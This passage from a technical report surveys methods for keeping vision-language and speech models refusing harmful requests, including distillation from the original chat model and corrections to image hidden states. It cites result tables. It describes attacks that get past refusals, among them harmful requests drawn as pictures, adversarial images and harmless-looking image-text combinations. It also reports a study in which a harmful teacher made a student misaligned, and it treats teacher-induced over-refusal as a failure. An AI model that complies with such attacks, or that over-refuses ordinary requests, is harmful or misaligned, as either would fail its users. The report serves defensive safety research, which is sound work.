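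### Evidence from speech models

Speech model developers have used self-written answers more than VLM developers have. Speech models have a similar architecture, with an audio encoder and a connector feeding a language model. In *DeSTA2.5-Audio*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a text description of each recording, including the spoken words and details such as the speaker's emotion. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer a prompt about the description and used that answer as the training target for the audio. They produced 5 million examples this way and trained only the connector.

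They also compared answers from different models on a smaller set of 500,000 examples. Llama-3.1-8B was the language model in every run.

| Language model's weights | Who wrote the answers | Speech tasks | Reasoning about sounds | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Itself | 66.1 | 61.3 | 91.5 |
| Frozen | Llama-3.1-70B | 69.4 | 67.4 | 89.7 |
| Frozen | Gemma3-12B | 58.2 | 32.3 | 90.9 |
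| LoRA | Itself | 66.5 | 64.9 | 91.2 |
| LoRA | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4 | 52.9 | 84.1 |

The LoRA runs are the closest to vision-language training because they change the language model itself. In these runs, training on answers from Qwen2.5 gave slightly better scores on speech tasks, but scores were 7 points lower on instruction following and 12 points lower on reasoning. When the language model was frozen, training on Qwen2.5's answers collapsed, and the model produced repetitive or meaningless output.

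The answers don't have to come from the same model. Those written by the larger Llama worked about as well as the model's own, presumably because their writing styles are similar. The larger Llama's answers were more predictable to Llama-3.1-8B (perplexity 2.2) than those of Qwen2.5 (3.5) or Gemma3 (4.9).

None of these controlled runs measured refusals. The finished DeSTA2.5-Audio refused 98.3% of AdvBench requests read aloud, about the same as a system that transcribes the speech and sends the text to Llama (98.1%). Its language model was frozen, so training could not weaken its refusals of text requests, but the result shows that those refusals can extend to spoken requests.

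*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compared how often models refused the same harmful requests given as text and as speech. DiVA, from *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data* (2024), is a speech model trained on a text model's responses to transcripts. It refused 99.2% of the requests as text and 98.3% as speech. LLaMA-Omni, another speech model built on Llama, refused 98.5% as text but 11.4% as speech.

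That difference is large, but the two models differ in more than their training answers. Qwen2-Audio, which Lu and colleagues list among the models trained on answers from other sources, refused 96.7% of the requests in both forms. A model can therefore refuse consistently without being trained on answers it wrote itself.

### Using self-written answers for images

A developer could apply this method to the LLaVA recipe with little change by having the original chat model, instead of GPT-4, write the answers from the captions. None of the work described here tested the safety of a VLM trained this way. In the nearest result, from Li, Lin and Pei, LLaVA's text scores fell after training on other models' answers but mostly held up after training on its own best answers.

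Distilling from a text teacher is harder with images than with speech, because a transcript contains nearly everything in a spoken request, while a caption omits most of a picture. Bousselham and colleagues raise this as a weakness of caption-based training. When a question is about something the caption leaves out, the chat model may invent an answer or reply that it doesn't have enough information. Training on these responses teaches the VLM to make things up or to give up on questions it could answer by looking at the image. DeSTA2.5-Audio often replied that it lacked information when given unfamiliar tasks. Lu and colleagues consider this a strength, but in a VLM it could look like over-refusal.

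For datasets that already have good answers, the rewriting template from Yang and colleagues avoids part of this problem. The chat model doesn't need to see the bus if the reference answer says it is blue. The developer should check that each rewritten answer still contains the reference answer and adds no visual details, and keep the original if it fails either check. Questions that require exact copying, such as the total on a receipt, should always keep their original answers, given the errors that LinguDistill introduced.

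Rewritten image answers still contain few refusals, so the training set should also include text prompts with the original chat model's answers. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that text a model generates itself can effectively replace its old training data in preventing forgetting, even for an instruction-tuned model. However, most of its experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters. The text prompts should include harmful ones, as with a KL penalty. Adding descriptions of harmful pictures could help refusals carry over to images.

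Writing all the answers before training takes little compute, but the VLM then never gets feedback on its own mistakes. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied text models learning to reason about safety. They found a better balance between safety and reasoning when the student wrote the answers during training than when it learned from a fixed set of answers it had written beforehand.

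## Distilling on answers the vision-language model writes itself

In on-policy distillation, the VLM is the student. It writes the answers and a teacher scores every token, so the VLM gets feedback on its own mistakes. The teacher can be the original chat model, but most safety experiments so far use a different model or a copy of the student with extra instructions.

### One round of training

1. The student samples an answer to a prompt, using its current weights.
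2. The frozen teacher processes the prompt and that answer, and outputs its own next-token probabilities at every position. It generates no text.
3. The trainer computes the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities at each position and updates the student to reduce it.
4. The updated student answers the next prompts, and the cycle repeats.

This method is the same as the KL penalty on anchoring texts, except that the student, the vision-language model, keeps rewriting the texts. Most versions use reverse KL. *PolicyAlign* (2026) argues that reverse KL suits safety because the student should avoid answers the teacher would almost never give, but needn't cover every answer the teacher might give.

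Say a VLM has learned to apologize and then help anyway. The original chat model's refusals contain no sentence that begins "However, I can", so training on them doesn't teach the VLM what to do after writing those words. In on-policy distillation, the VLM writes those words itself, and the teacher's probabilities push the next ones toward a refusal. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded such an answer after 250 training steps, when their student apologized for not listing tools that collect email addresses and then gave information about some. By step 500 it simply refused.

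Only the prompt comes before an answer's first token, so the teacher's probabilities there are the same whoever writes the answer. If a VLM has lost its refusals at that token, a KL penalty on fixed texts already gives the full correction there. Distilling on the VLM's own answers adds something only from the second token onward, and only if the teacher can still switch to refusing after a harmful start. Qi and colleagues' chat model often couldn't after only five harmful tokens.

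Distilling on the VLM's own answers should add little while the VLM is still close to the original model, because the two models then write nearly the same answers. It seems better suited to repairing a VLM that has already drifted. Generating new answers throughout training takes more computation than scoring stored ones.

### The original language model as teacher

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the loop for a similar repair in *Pailitao-MMSearch*. They built a shopping-search model from the language model Qwen3-0.6B and a frozen image encoder, and trained it on 800 million examples about products and shoppers' behavior. In a second stage, the model answered general prompts and the original Qwen3 scored its answers, while the shopping training continued.

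| Benchmark | Original | After shopping training | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 55.2 | 16.2 | 32.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 54.5 | 39.4 | 47.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 44.6 | 39.2 | 38.6 |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 42.6 | 35.8 | 36.9 |
| INCLUDE (many languages) | 34.4 | 29.5 | 29.0 |

Distillation recovered about half of the loss in instruction following and two fifths of the loss in mathematics, but almost none of the lost knowledge. The final model averages the weights from before and after distillation, so the distilled model on its own may have recovered more. The original model's scores come from Qwen's own report, so the size of each loss is approximate.

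This may mean that the loop repairs how a model approaches an answer better than it restores facts. Refusing is one way of answering, so it might recover too, but Ye and colleagues measured only language ability. Irawan and colleagues also used the original model as the teacher, but scored answers from a dataset, and they didn't test refusals either.

### A safer teacher from another family

Shang and colleagues ran the most direct test of safety in a VLM, using a teacher other than the student's original model. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, is a small text-only model whose developers rewrote unsafe web pages into safer text and refusal dialogues before pretraining on them. Its safety survives later fine-tuning much better than safety training added after pretraining does. The model is otherwise weak, scoring 26.6% on MMLU, barely above guessing. Shang and colleagues wanted to transfer its durable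 safety without also transferring its weakness.

Their student was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, already fine-tuned on VLGuard's safety examples. The student wrote answers to text-only safety prompts, and SafeLM scored them. It also trained with ordinary cross-entropy on VLGuard and on LLaVA-1.5's image data. The team then fine-tuned the student on ScienceQA, a set of harmless science questions, to test whether its safety would last.

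| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ASR on VLGuard | ASR after ScienceQA training | ScienceQA accuracy | TextVQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 48.0 | 46.8 | 80.7 | 75.5 |
| VLGuard fine-tuning | 0.0 | 33.3 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| With distillation from SafeLM | 0.0 | 8.8 | 79.9 | 74.5 |

The distilled model kept most of its safety and lost about one point on each visual benchmark. VLGuard fine-tuning alone lowered the score on TextVQA, which tests reading text in pictures, by 11 points. Surprisingly, the teacher seems to have preserved refusals on a test with images, even though it had no vision and scored answers to prompts without images.

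The distilled model also trained on LLaVA-1.5's images, while the paper describes the comparison model as trained on VLGuard alone. This difference in data could explain the TextVQA scores and perhaps part of the lower ASR. Training a model on the same images without the teacher would have settled this. The safety test also comes from the same dataset as the safety training, and the experiment doesn't measure over-refusal.

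The text-only experiments have better controls. Their students all start from SmolLM2-1.7B, SafeLM's ordinary counterpart, and the later fine-tuning uses grade-school mathematics. The ASR is an average over four sets of harmful requests.

| Teacher | Who writes the answers | ASR before | ASR after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary safety training | – | 2.6 | 14.2 |
| Model with ordinary safety training | Student | 1.8 | 15.8 |
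| SafeLM | SafeLM | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| SafeLM | Student | 0.2 | 5.2 |

Durable safety required both SafeLM and answers written by the student. (The comparison between the last two rows isn't perfectly clean, because the team used forward KL for the teacher's answers and reverse KL for the student's.)

The teacher in the second row got its safety training after pretraining, as an original chat model usually does. Distilling from it made the student safe, but that safety was no more durable. A developer who restores a VLM's refusals by distilling from its original chat model should therefore expect to protect them again in the next round of fine-tuning. When at least a fifth of the later training data was harmful, even the student distilled from SafeLM was about as unsafe as one with ordinary safety training, although SafeLM itself remained much safer.

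### Comparing models with different vocabularies

Qwen and SafeLM split text into different tokens, so a per-token KL between them is undefined. For such pairs, Shang and colleagues use GOLD, which first groups tokens that cover the same stretch of text. For example, SafeLM has a single token for "ammonium", while Llama-3.2-3B, another of their students, splits the word into "ammon" and "ium". GOLD multiplies Llama's probabilities for the two pieces and compares the product with the probability that SafeLM, the teacher, gives the whole word.

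Within each group, GOLD then uses a symmetric divergence related to KL to compare the probabilities of tokens spelled identically in both vocabularies. For tokens with no match, it sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and adds up the differences between probabilities of equal rank. This second comparison is crude because it ignores which tokens the probabilities belong to.

The grouping is essential because an older method, which pairs tokens by position, mismatches them after the first word that the tokenizers split differently. For Llama-3.2-3B, ASR after mathematics training was 11.6% with GOLD, 23.6% with the older method, and 18.7% with ordinary safety training without a teacher. Anchoring a VLM to its own original model avoids this problem because the two normally share a tokenizer.

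### Bringing student and teacher closer first

A shared tokenizer isn't enough for distillation if the two models write very differently. VOLD, which uses a text-only teacher to teach a VLM to reason, therefore starts by fine-tuning the student on the teacher's reasoning. Bousselham and colleagues tested this step by varying the source of the reasoning and whether the reinforcement learning (RL) that followed was combined with distillation.

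| Initial fine-tuning on answers from | Second stage | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 21.9 | 40.3 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL | 24.4 | 41.1 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL and distillation | 24.5 | 41.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, the teacher | RL | 24.0 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, the teacher | RL and distillation | 28.0 | 45.0 | 32.0 |

All three benchmarks test reasoning about images, not safety. Distillation added between 2 and 7 points when the student had learned to write like its teacher, but nothing when it had learned to write like DeepSeek-R1. Distillation also didn't help after only 500 steps of initial fine-tuning, and the gains from it leveled off once the initial fine-tuning reached about 3,000 steps.

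That preparation itself lowered the LogicVista score from 40.3 to 28.9, before the second stage raised it again. On the visual benchmark MMStar, the finished model's perception score fell from 58.4 to 54.4, while its reasoning score rose from 53.5 to 55.9. A model that had learned to reason from images also got better at reasoning and worse at perception, so the lack of images in training probably isn't the cause.

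A developer who distills from the original chat model throughout vision-language training shouldn't need this preparation, but one repairing a finished VLM might. Ye and colleagues managed without a separate preparation stage, but some general conversation they had mixed into the shopping data may have kept the models close.

### Learning the teacher's failures

The main objection to on-policy distillation is that the student learns whatever the teacher does on the student's text, including the teacher's mistakes. A developer can check fixed answers and throw out the bad ones, but in on-policy distillation the teacher writes no answers to check.

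*Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared on-policy distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions. The student was the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the teacher was the 8-billion-parameter version, and both could see the images. The teacher finished 99% of its solutions to chart questions, but only 78% of its solutions to geometry problems before reaching the 1,536-token limit.

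On charts, on-policy distillation with 300 questions reached 82.6% accuracy, close to the 84.0% that fine-tuning reached with 3,000. On geometry with 900 problems, distillation reached 40.2%, compared with 48.1% for fine-tuning. The distilled student finished 63% of its solutions, compared with 76% after fine-tuning, and this difference in completion accounted for 6.6 points of the 7.9-point accuracy gap.

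On-policy distillation also lowered the share of solutions that the fine-tuned student finished, from 76% to 62%. Most of the drop took only about 40 training steps. Switching to forward KL didn't help, and neither did computing the loss only on finished answers.

The likely cause is that the teacher gets stuck where the student does. Yang and colleagues took the first 256 tokens of solutions that the distilled student had failed to finish and had the teacher continue them. The teacher finished 34% of them, compared with 90% when it continued solutions the student had finished. The unfinished solutions may belong to harder problems, which would explain some of the difference. Fine-tuning on every solution the teacher finished, whether right or wrong, reached 47.3%, so most of the benefit of filtering seems to come from removing unfinished solutions.

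This experiment measured accuracy and completion, but refusals could have a similar problem. If a drifted VLM begins a harmful answer and the original chat model would continue it, distillation trains the VLM to continue it too. A developer can test for this before training by having the chat model continue the VLM's half-written harmful answers and counting how often it stops. If it rarely stops, fixed refusals are the better choice for those prompts.

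An unsafe teacher can pass safety problems to its student even on harmless prompts, so filtering the prompts doesn't make that teacher safe to use. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this on text models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a teacher to give harmful responses, then had it score a well-behaved student's answers to benign prompts. The student became misaligned, more so than when it trained on text the teacher had written.

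In the same experiments, Askin and colleagues also found that an aligned teacher restored alignment in a misaligned student. The teacher and student had started from the same model, as a VLM's language model and its original chat model do. They did not test VLMs, but if the result carries over, distilling from the original chat model might preserve some safety even with ordinary prompts.

### The cost of safety training

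Safety training often reduces reasoning ability, a loss researchers call the safety tax. The comparison by Fu and colleagues suggests that on-policy self-distillation can remove most of it, though their evidence is text-only. Their teacher is a frozen copy of the student that gets an added instruction, either to refuse when the prompt is harmful or to answer helpfully when it is harmless. The student never gets the instruction, so it has to learn the behavior itself.

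The alternative was to fine-tune each model on a fixed set of answers it had written beforehand, with instructions to refuse the harmful prompts. The table shows average results for five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 |
| Fixed answers the model wrote earlier | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 |
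| On-policy self-distillation | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 |

The drop in reasoning scores shrank from 3.5 points to 0.4, and the models were also safer. Over-refusal remained a problem and varied a lot. Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8% of one set of harmless prompts after on-policy training and 7.6% after training on fixed answers. The on-policy version also matched the teacher's full probabilities, while the other trained only on sampled text, so part of the gain may come from that richer signal rather than from who writes the answers and when.

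Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each turned the untrained model's unsafe answers into safe ones. In a test of three instructions, that rate ranged from 9% to 78%, and in all three models they tried, instructions with higher rates led to fewer harmful answers after training. The same check would work for an original chat model. If it refuses few of the requests that the VLM answers, the VLM can learn little from it.

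In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) applied self-distillation to safety in a VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B. They used 1,447 image-request pairs, chosen to cover cases where the image and the request each look harmless but the combination may not be. The teacher was a frozen copy of the VLM that was given written notes on what the image and request showed and what remained uncertain. To preserve general ability, they mixed in 2,500 ordinary conversations, using a cross-entropy loss on these.

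The first two columns of the table give the share of answers that a judge model rated both safe and helpful. MOSSBench consists of harmless requests that look risky, and MMStar measures general visual ability.

| Training | SIUO and HoliSafe | MOSSBench | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 29.3 | 64.0 |
| Careful notes | 53.5 | 37.0 | 62.3 |
| Careful notes, but for the wrong input | 43.6 | 31.0 | 58.1 |
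| Older notes that guess at bad motives | 41.7 | 12.6 | 53.0 |
| Careful notes, no ordinary conversations | 50.0 | 36.6 | 52.4 |

The older notes made the teacher overcautious, and the student learned this from the teacher without ever seeing the notes. On MOSSBench, the student's score fell to less than half of the untrained model's. In the last row, the model trained without the ordinary conversations was nearly as safe but lost 9.9 points on MMStar, so the loop doesn't protect general ability by itself. Deng and colleagues were teaching a finished VLM new judgment, not restoring what it had lost in vision-language training, so the result supports the technique more than it supports anchoring.

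*EOPSA* (2026) raises two further problems with scoring every token for safety. The teacher's guidance breaks down late in an answer that has already gone wrong, and the instructions added to the teacher change its style, so the student is partly trained to copy wording unrelated to safety. Using an original chat model without instructions avoids the style problem, and shorter answers should help with the first problem. In Fu and colleagues' measurements, the teacher and the untrained student differed most in the first 10 tokens, and the difference faded after about 30. A developer could therefore stop the student after a few dozen tokens on harmful prompts, which would also save most of the compute used for generation. A chat model that assesses each request before answering would need a later cutoff.

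## Carrying the text model's refusals over to requests with images

A VLM can keep all the text refusals of its original chat model and still comply when the same content appears in a picture. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* with 20,531 pictures of weapons, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography. They had a VLM caption each picture, then told three VLMs to describe the harmful content from either the caption or the picture. The table shows the percentage of safe answers for guns.

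| VLM | Its original chat model, caption | VLM, caption | VLM, picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 52.5 | 51.9 | 2.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 39.5 | 39.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.4 | 86.9 | 5.7 |

Unlike the VLMs that Lee and colleagues trained, these lost almost none of their safety on text prompts, perhaps because the two studies used such different prompts. When given images, they hardly ever answered safely. It isn't clear that a model should refuse to describe a photograph of a gun, so these results are stronger evidence that refusals fail to carry over to images than that the models are dangerous.

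The usual explanation for why refusals fail to carry over to images is a gap between the model's representations of images and text. Each layer of a language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token, and safety training taught the chat model to refuse based on hidden states that came from words. LLaVA's connector is trained only to help the model produce correct captions and answers, so the vectors it produces for an image can lie far from those of any word. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaVA-1.5's image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other. A penalty computed only on text prompts doesn't directly address this gap.

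### Whether the gap causes unsafe answers

Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the size of the gap and the rate of unsafe answers across a handful of VLMs, but the gap may not cause the unsafe answers. With so few models, the correlation could easily be due to chance, and the models also differ in their training data.

Interventions are better evidence. Xu and colleagues added the average hidden state of a picture's caption to the hidden state of every image token. This made safe answers more common, especially when it was done in the layers where refusals form. But the caption's hidden state also carries the harmful content, so adding it is a bit like telling the model in words what the picture shows. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of moving the image tokens' hidden states closer to those of text.

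Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, avoided part of this problem by putting the harmful content in the text. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of harmful text requests, but to 56.9% of them with a blank picture attached. The harmful words were the same in both cases, so a failure to understand the picture can't explain the difference. Removing the shift that a meaningless picture causes brought most of the refusals back. But they measured the shift largely on harmful requests, which the model refuses without a picture and often answers with one. The measured shift may therefore include the difference between refusing and answering, so removing it could produce refusals without closing any gap.

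The direction of the shift is also uncertain. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed a refusal direction from text alone by subtracting the average hidden state for accepted prompts from the average for refused ones. In Gemma-3-4B, the hidden states for harmful and harmless pictures both pointed strongly toward refusal. This is the opposite of what a simple account of the gap would predict, but it fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a blank picture makes some models refuse more and others less. A component common to all pictures had hidden the information about harm. Once D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for randomly colored images, harmful pictures' hidden states pointed toward refusal and harmless ones' pointed away from it.

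A model can also understand the picture and still give an unsafe answer. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the model seemed to overlook the dangerous part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to that part and helped anyway. For example, it correctly identified a firearm and then advised on how to swap its components.

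Li and colleagues found that about 5 directions in a model's internal activations captured its text refusals, while capturing refusals prompted by pictures took at least 50. This held for natively multimodal models too, so a poorly matched connector can't be the whole explanation. Changing how a model represents images changes how often it refuses, but no experiment has shown that the distance between image and text representations makes the answers unsafe.

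### Pulling hidden states toward a caption

Text-guided alignment (TGA), by Xu and colleagues, changes stage 2 of the LLaVA recipe. For each training image, LLaVA-1.5-13B writes a caption, and a retrieval model finds a related text from a collection of 1.16 million texts.

1. The VLM processes the caption with gradients turned off, and the trainer stores the average hidden state C in every layer.
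2. The VLM processes the retrieved text, the image and the instruction together. The trainer averages the hidden states of the image tokens (I) and of the retrieved text (R) in every layer.
3. The trainer adds a guiding loss to the usual cross-entropy on the answer and updates the model.

The guiding loss is a sum over layers of

−cos(I, C) + log( 1 + exp( cos(R, C) − cos(I, C) ) ),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The first term pulls the image toward its caption. The second is large when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is, so the image has to match its own caption better than a merely related text does.

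Xu and colleagues built their model on Mistral-7B-Instruct with LLaVA-1.5's training data. Averaged over the seven categories of harmful pictures, it gave safe answers 21% of the time, compared with 1% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same chat model but other data. The chat model alone gave safe answers to the captions 34% of the time. Visual ability did not suffer, as the new model scored 34.6 on MM-Vet, a test of combined visual skills, compared with 32.9 for LLaVA-1.5 rebuilt on Mistral.

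The finished model also retrieves a text for every picture a user sends. The collection includes 5,000 harmful texts, so some of the benefit might come from harmful words entering the prompt. But giving the retrieved texts to LLaVA-1.5 made no significant difference, and a version of TGA without retrieval was still safer than LLaVA-1.5. The tests did not cover over-refusal, which is a concern because the method makes models decline to describe alcohol.

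TGA can only carry over refusals that the model still has for text, and its loss has no term to preserve them. Its target, the caption's hidden states, comes from the VLM being trained, so it can drift, as it does with LinguDistill's key-value sharing. Taking those states from the frozen original chat model and adding a KL penalty on text prompts would address both weaknesses, but Xu and colleagues tried neither change.

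### Narrowing the distance in stage 1

ReGap, the method of Yang, Stice and colleagues, acts earlier, while only the connector is training. Its loss is

L = CE(caption) + α · (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖ vₐ − t_b ‖²,

where the v's are the m image vectors that enter the language model and the t's are the n word embeddings of the caption. The trainer sets α during a warm-up so that the two terms are about the same size, then keeps it fixed.

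For each image vector, the average squared distance to the caption's word vectors equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant. The penalty therefore pulls every patch toward the same point, whether it shows a bus or the sky, and only the caption loss keeps the patches distinct.

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a smaller gap means safer answers by training LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without the penalty. The rate of unsafe answers, averaged over seven sets of harmful requests with images, fell from 50.4% without the penalty to 44.8% with it. The text-only Vicuna's rate was 12.4%, so the penalty removed only about 15% of the difference in safety, even though it made the gap much smaller. Average visual ability also fell from 49.6 to 48.5, and accuracy at reading text in pictures fell from 58.2% to 55.6%, so some of the safety gain could come from the model understanding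 pictures less well. Two other VLMs, trained on part of their usual data, improved more. ShareGPT4V's rate fell from 39.5% to 30.6%, and MiniGPT-4's fell from 54.4% to 30.1% on the three sets it could handle.

The penalty worked best on the vectors entering the first layer. On harmful requests paired with pictures from the web, it cut unsafe answers from 68.3% to 52.0%. Applying it to deeper layers lowered the rate only to about 63%. Applying it in stage 2 lowered the rate only to 67% and sometimes made the model collapse. TGA does constrain deeper layers in stage 2, but it compares averages, so individual tokens can differ more.

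A developer could use ReGap in stage 1 and a KL penalty on text prompts in stage 2. The two would address separate problems, but nobody seems to have tested them together.

### Correcting the hidden states of a finished model

Liu, Shang and colleagues' correction, CMRM, requires no training. It runs the user's text once without a picture and once with a meaningless one, and takes the last token's hidden state in each layer. Calling these h(text) and h(blank), the corrected state for the real input is

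h(text + picture) + α · ( h(text) − h(blank) ).

The paper's final formula subtracts this vector, but its derivation adds it, and adding it moves the state toward text. The sample-level version repeats the measurement for every request. The dataset-level version finds the main direction of the differences over a set of examples once and reuses it, which takes much less computation.

LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of harmful requests with harmless pictures. The dataset-level version reduced this to 5.4%, and the sample-level version to 3.2%. Accuracy on science questions fell from 68.0% to 65.9% and 66.1%, respectively. The best value of α was about 1, and at 2 the model malfunctioned. Liu and colleagues did not test borderline harmless requests.

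If the attached picture is itself the meaningless one and α is 1, the formula reduces to h(text), so the correction substitutes the state from the run without a picture. This works well when the text is harmful, but when only the picture is harmful, the correction moves the model toward its reaction to a harmless request. Yang and colleagues show this effect by comparing ReGap and CMRM on the same version of LLaVA-1.5. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

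| Requests | No remedy | ReGap | CMRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, related web picture | 68.3 | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| Harmful text, adversarial picture | 59.1 | 48.0 | 41.0 |
| Innocent text, harm in a generated picture | 31.4 | 29.8 | 30.1 |
| Innocent text, harmful words in the picture | 30.4 | 25.9 | 32.8 |
| FigStep (whole request drawn as a picture) | 59.0 | 58.8 | 62.8 |

Both methods help when the text is harmful, but not with FigStep. The method of D'Incà and colleagues is more selective. It subtracts the component common to all pictures from the hidden state, then pushes the model toward refusal only if what remains already points in the refusal direction. The method needs harmful text to find that direction, but no harmful pictures.

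### Reading the same question as text and as a picture

A picture of a sentence, unlike most pictures, has an exact text equivalent. One model can then be both teacher and student. The teacher reads a question as text, the student reads the same question as a picture, and training moves the student's answers toward the teacher's. With full probabilities, the loss would be

KL( model given the text || model given the picture ),

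averaged over the tokens of the answer.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, used self-distillation of this kind to repair reasoning. They rendered GSM8K's word problems as black text on a white background. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.56% of the problems when they were given as text but only 30.71% when they were given as pictures. It could read the pictures, since it got 94.77% right when it transcribed each one first and solved its own transcript in a second pass. When it answered directly from the pictures, it skipped the working, and its responses averaged 32 characters, compared with 618 for text.

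The team collected the model's answers to the text versions of the training problems, kept the correct ones and paired each with a picture of its problem. They then fine-tuned the language model on these pairs with LoRA, leaving the image encoder frozen. Accuracy rose to 92.72% on the test pictures and increased slightly on text, to 94.09%. In InternVL3-8B, the gap between text and picture accuracy shrank from 35.5 points to 0.2. The paper calls the method on-policy, but the model generated its answers before training, so in this report's terms it is distillation on fixed, self-written answers.

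These results all measure reasoning, and Sun and colleagues did not test refusals. No published experiment appears to have used a model's refusals of text requests to train it on pictures of the same requests. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) distills between text and pictures of that text within one model, but to compress long texts. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies self-distillation to safety across languages. The student receives a harmful request in a language with little training data, such as Javanese, while the teacher also receives the English version. DeSTA2.5-Audio, whose refusals extended to spoken requests, is the closest precedent in another medium.

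The safety version would be easy to build from the anchoring texts described earlier. The trainer renders each prompt as an image and trains the VLM to give the original chat model's answer to the text. The chat model can also supply full probabilities, because it can read the text. The training set needs harmless prompts too, or the VLM may learn to refuse any image of writing. It should also include several fonts and sizes, since Sun and colleagues found that changing the font could shift accuracy by up to 47 points, and that handwriting lowered it most.

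Some evidence suggests that training on pictures matters. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) fine-tuned VLMs on threat-related images, on text, or on both. Images alone gave the safest models, which the paper explains by saying that safety learned from text stays inactive when an attack arrives as a picture. The VLM that Shang and colleagues distilled from a text-only teacher is only weak evidence against this, because it had also trained on safety examples with images. Self-distillation on requests drawn as pictures would not rely on transfer from text, at least for this kind of picture.

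### One request in three forms

Take a request for help making a toxic gas from two household cleaners. A user could send it in three ways.

| Form | Typed text | Picture | What the original chat model can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "How do I make a toxic gas from bleach and ammonia?" | None | A refusal |
| Drawn text | "Answer the question in the image." | The same question, drawn | The same refusal, if the trainer gives it the question as text |
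| Combination | "How do I mix these?" | A bottle of bleach and a bottle of ammonia | A request to say what "these" are |

A KL penalty on text prompts covers the first form directly, and self-distillation could cover the second. Current models already handle the second form fairly well. Li and colleagues drew harmful requests as pictures and asked in neutral words for the steps of the activity shown. Ten open models refused between 61.7% and 100% of the time, and all ten refused these pictures more often than they refused pictures of harmful scenes.

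The third form has no text original with a refusal to copy. The sentence and the picture are each harmless alone, and the chat model receives only the sentence. Copying the refusal from the first form would also be wrong, because this user may be cleaning a bathroom and need a warning that the mixture gives off toxic gas.

Combinations like this remain difficult. In a pilot test by Xiao and colleagues, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harm was in the text and 53.3% when it was in the picture. On SIUO, a set of harmless sentences and harmless pictures that are unsafe together, Qwen3-VL-8B gave unsafe answers 46.7% of the time. ShiftDC, a general correction for the effect of images described in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's attack success rate on another set of such combinations from 56.7% to 86.5%.

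Xiao and colleagues' own method, SRT, did much better. It starts from the average difference in hidden states between harmful text that the model refuses and risky image-text pairs that it answers, so it still needs risky examples with images. It then trains only this vector, leaving the model frozen, so that the vector keeps its effect on risky pairs and loses it on harmless ones. Adding the vector lowered the unsafe rate on SIUO to 19.8% and raised the share of answers that were both safe and helpful from 38.2% to 69.9%. SRT's excellent scores on VLSBench and MM-Vet deserve less weight because its training examples come from those two sets.

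The other option is to write the missing text. If the teacher is given a description saying that the bottles contain bleach and ammonia, the danger is evident from the text. Deng and colleagues gave their teacher notes of this kind, which account for most of their method's benefit. On-policy training raised the share of safe and helpful answers on their main test by 9.6 points with the notes and by 2.2 points without them. Descriptions that include guesses about motives cause over-refusal, as the team's older notes showed.

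*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes a useful method for building training data. A teacher model writes a question about an image, and the question is kept only if it looks ordinary without the image, the image clearly supports its premise, and a full answer would enable harm. Each image then appears twice in the training set, once with that question and a refusal and once with a harmless question and a normal answer, so the VLM can't learn to refuse based on the image alone. The teacher also adds a short follow-up to each refusal with safe alternatives. For the two bottles, the follow-up could explain how to clean a bathroom with only one of them.

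## Penalizing distance in weight space

A weight penalty compares the two models' weights instead of their outputs, so it can be used even though the original chat model can't see images. But the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently the models behave.

### Two weight penalties

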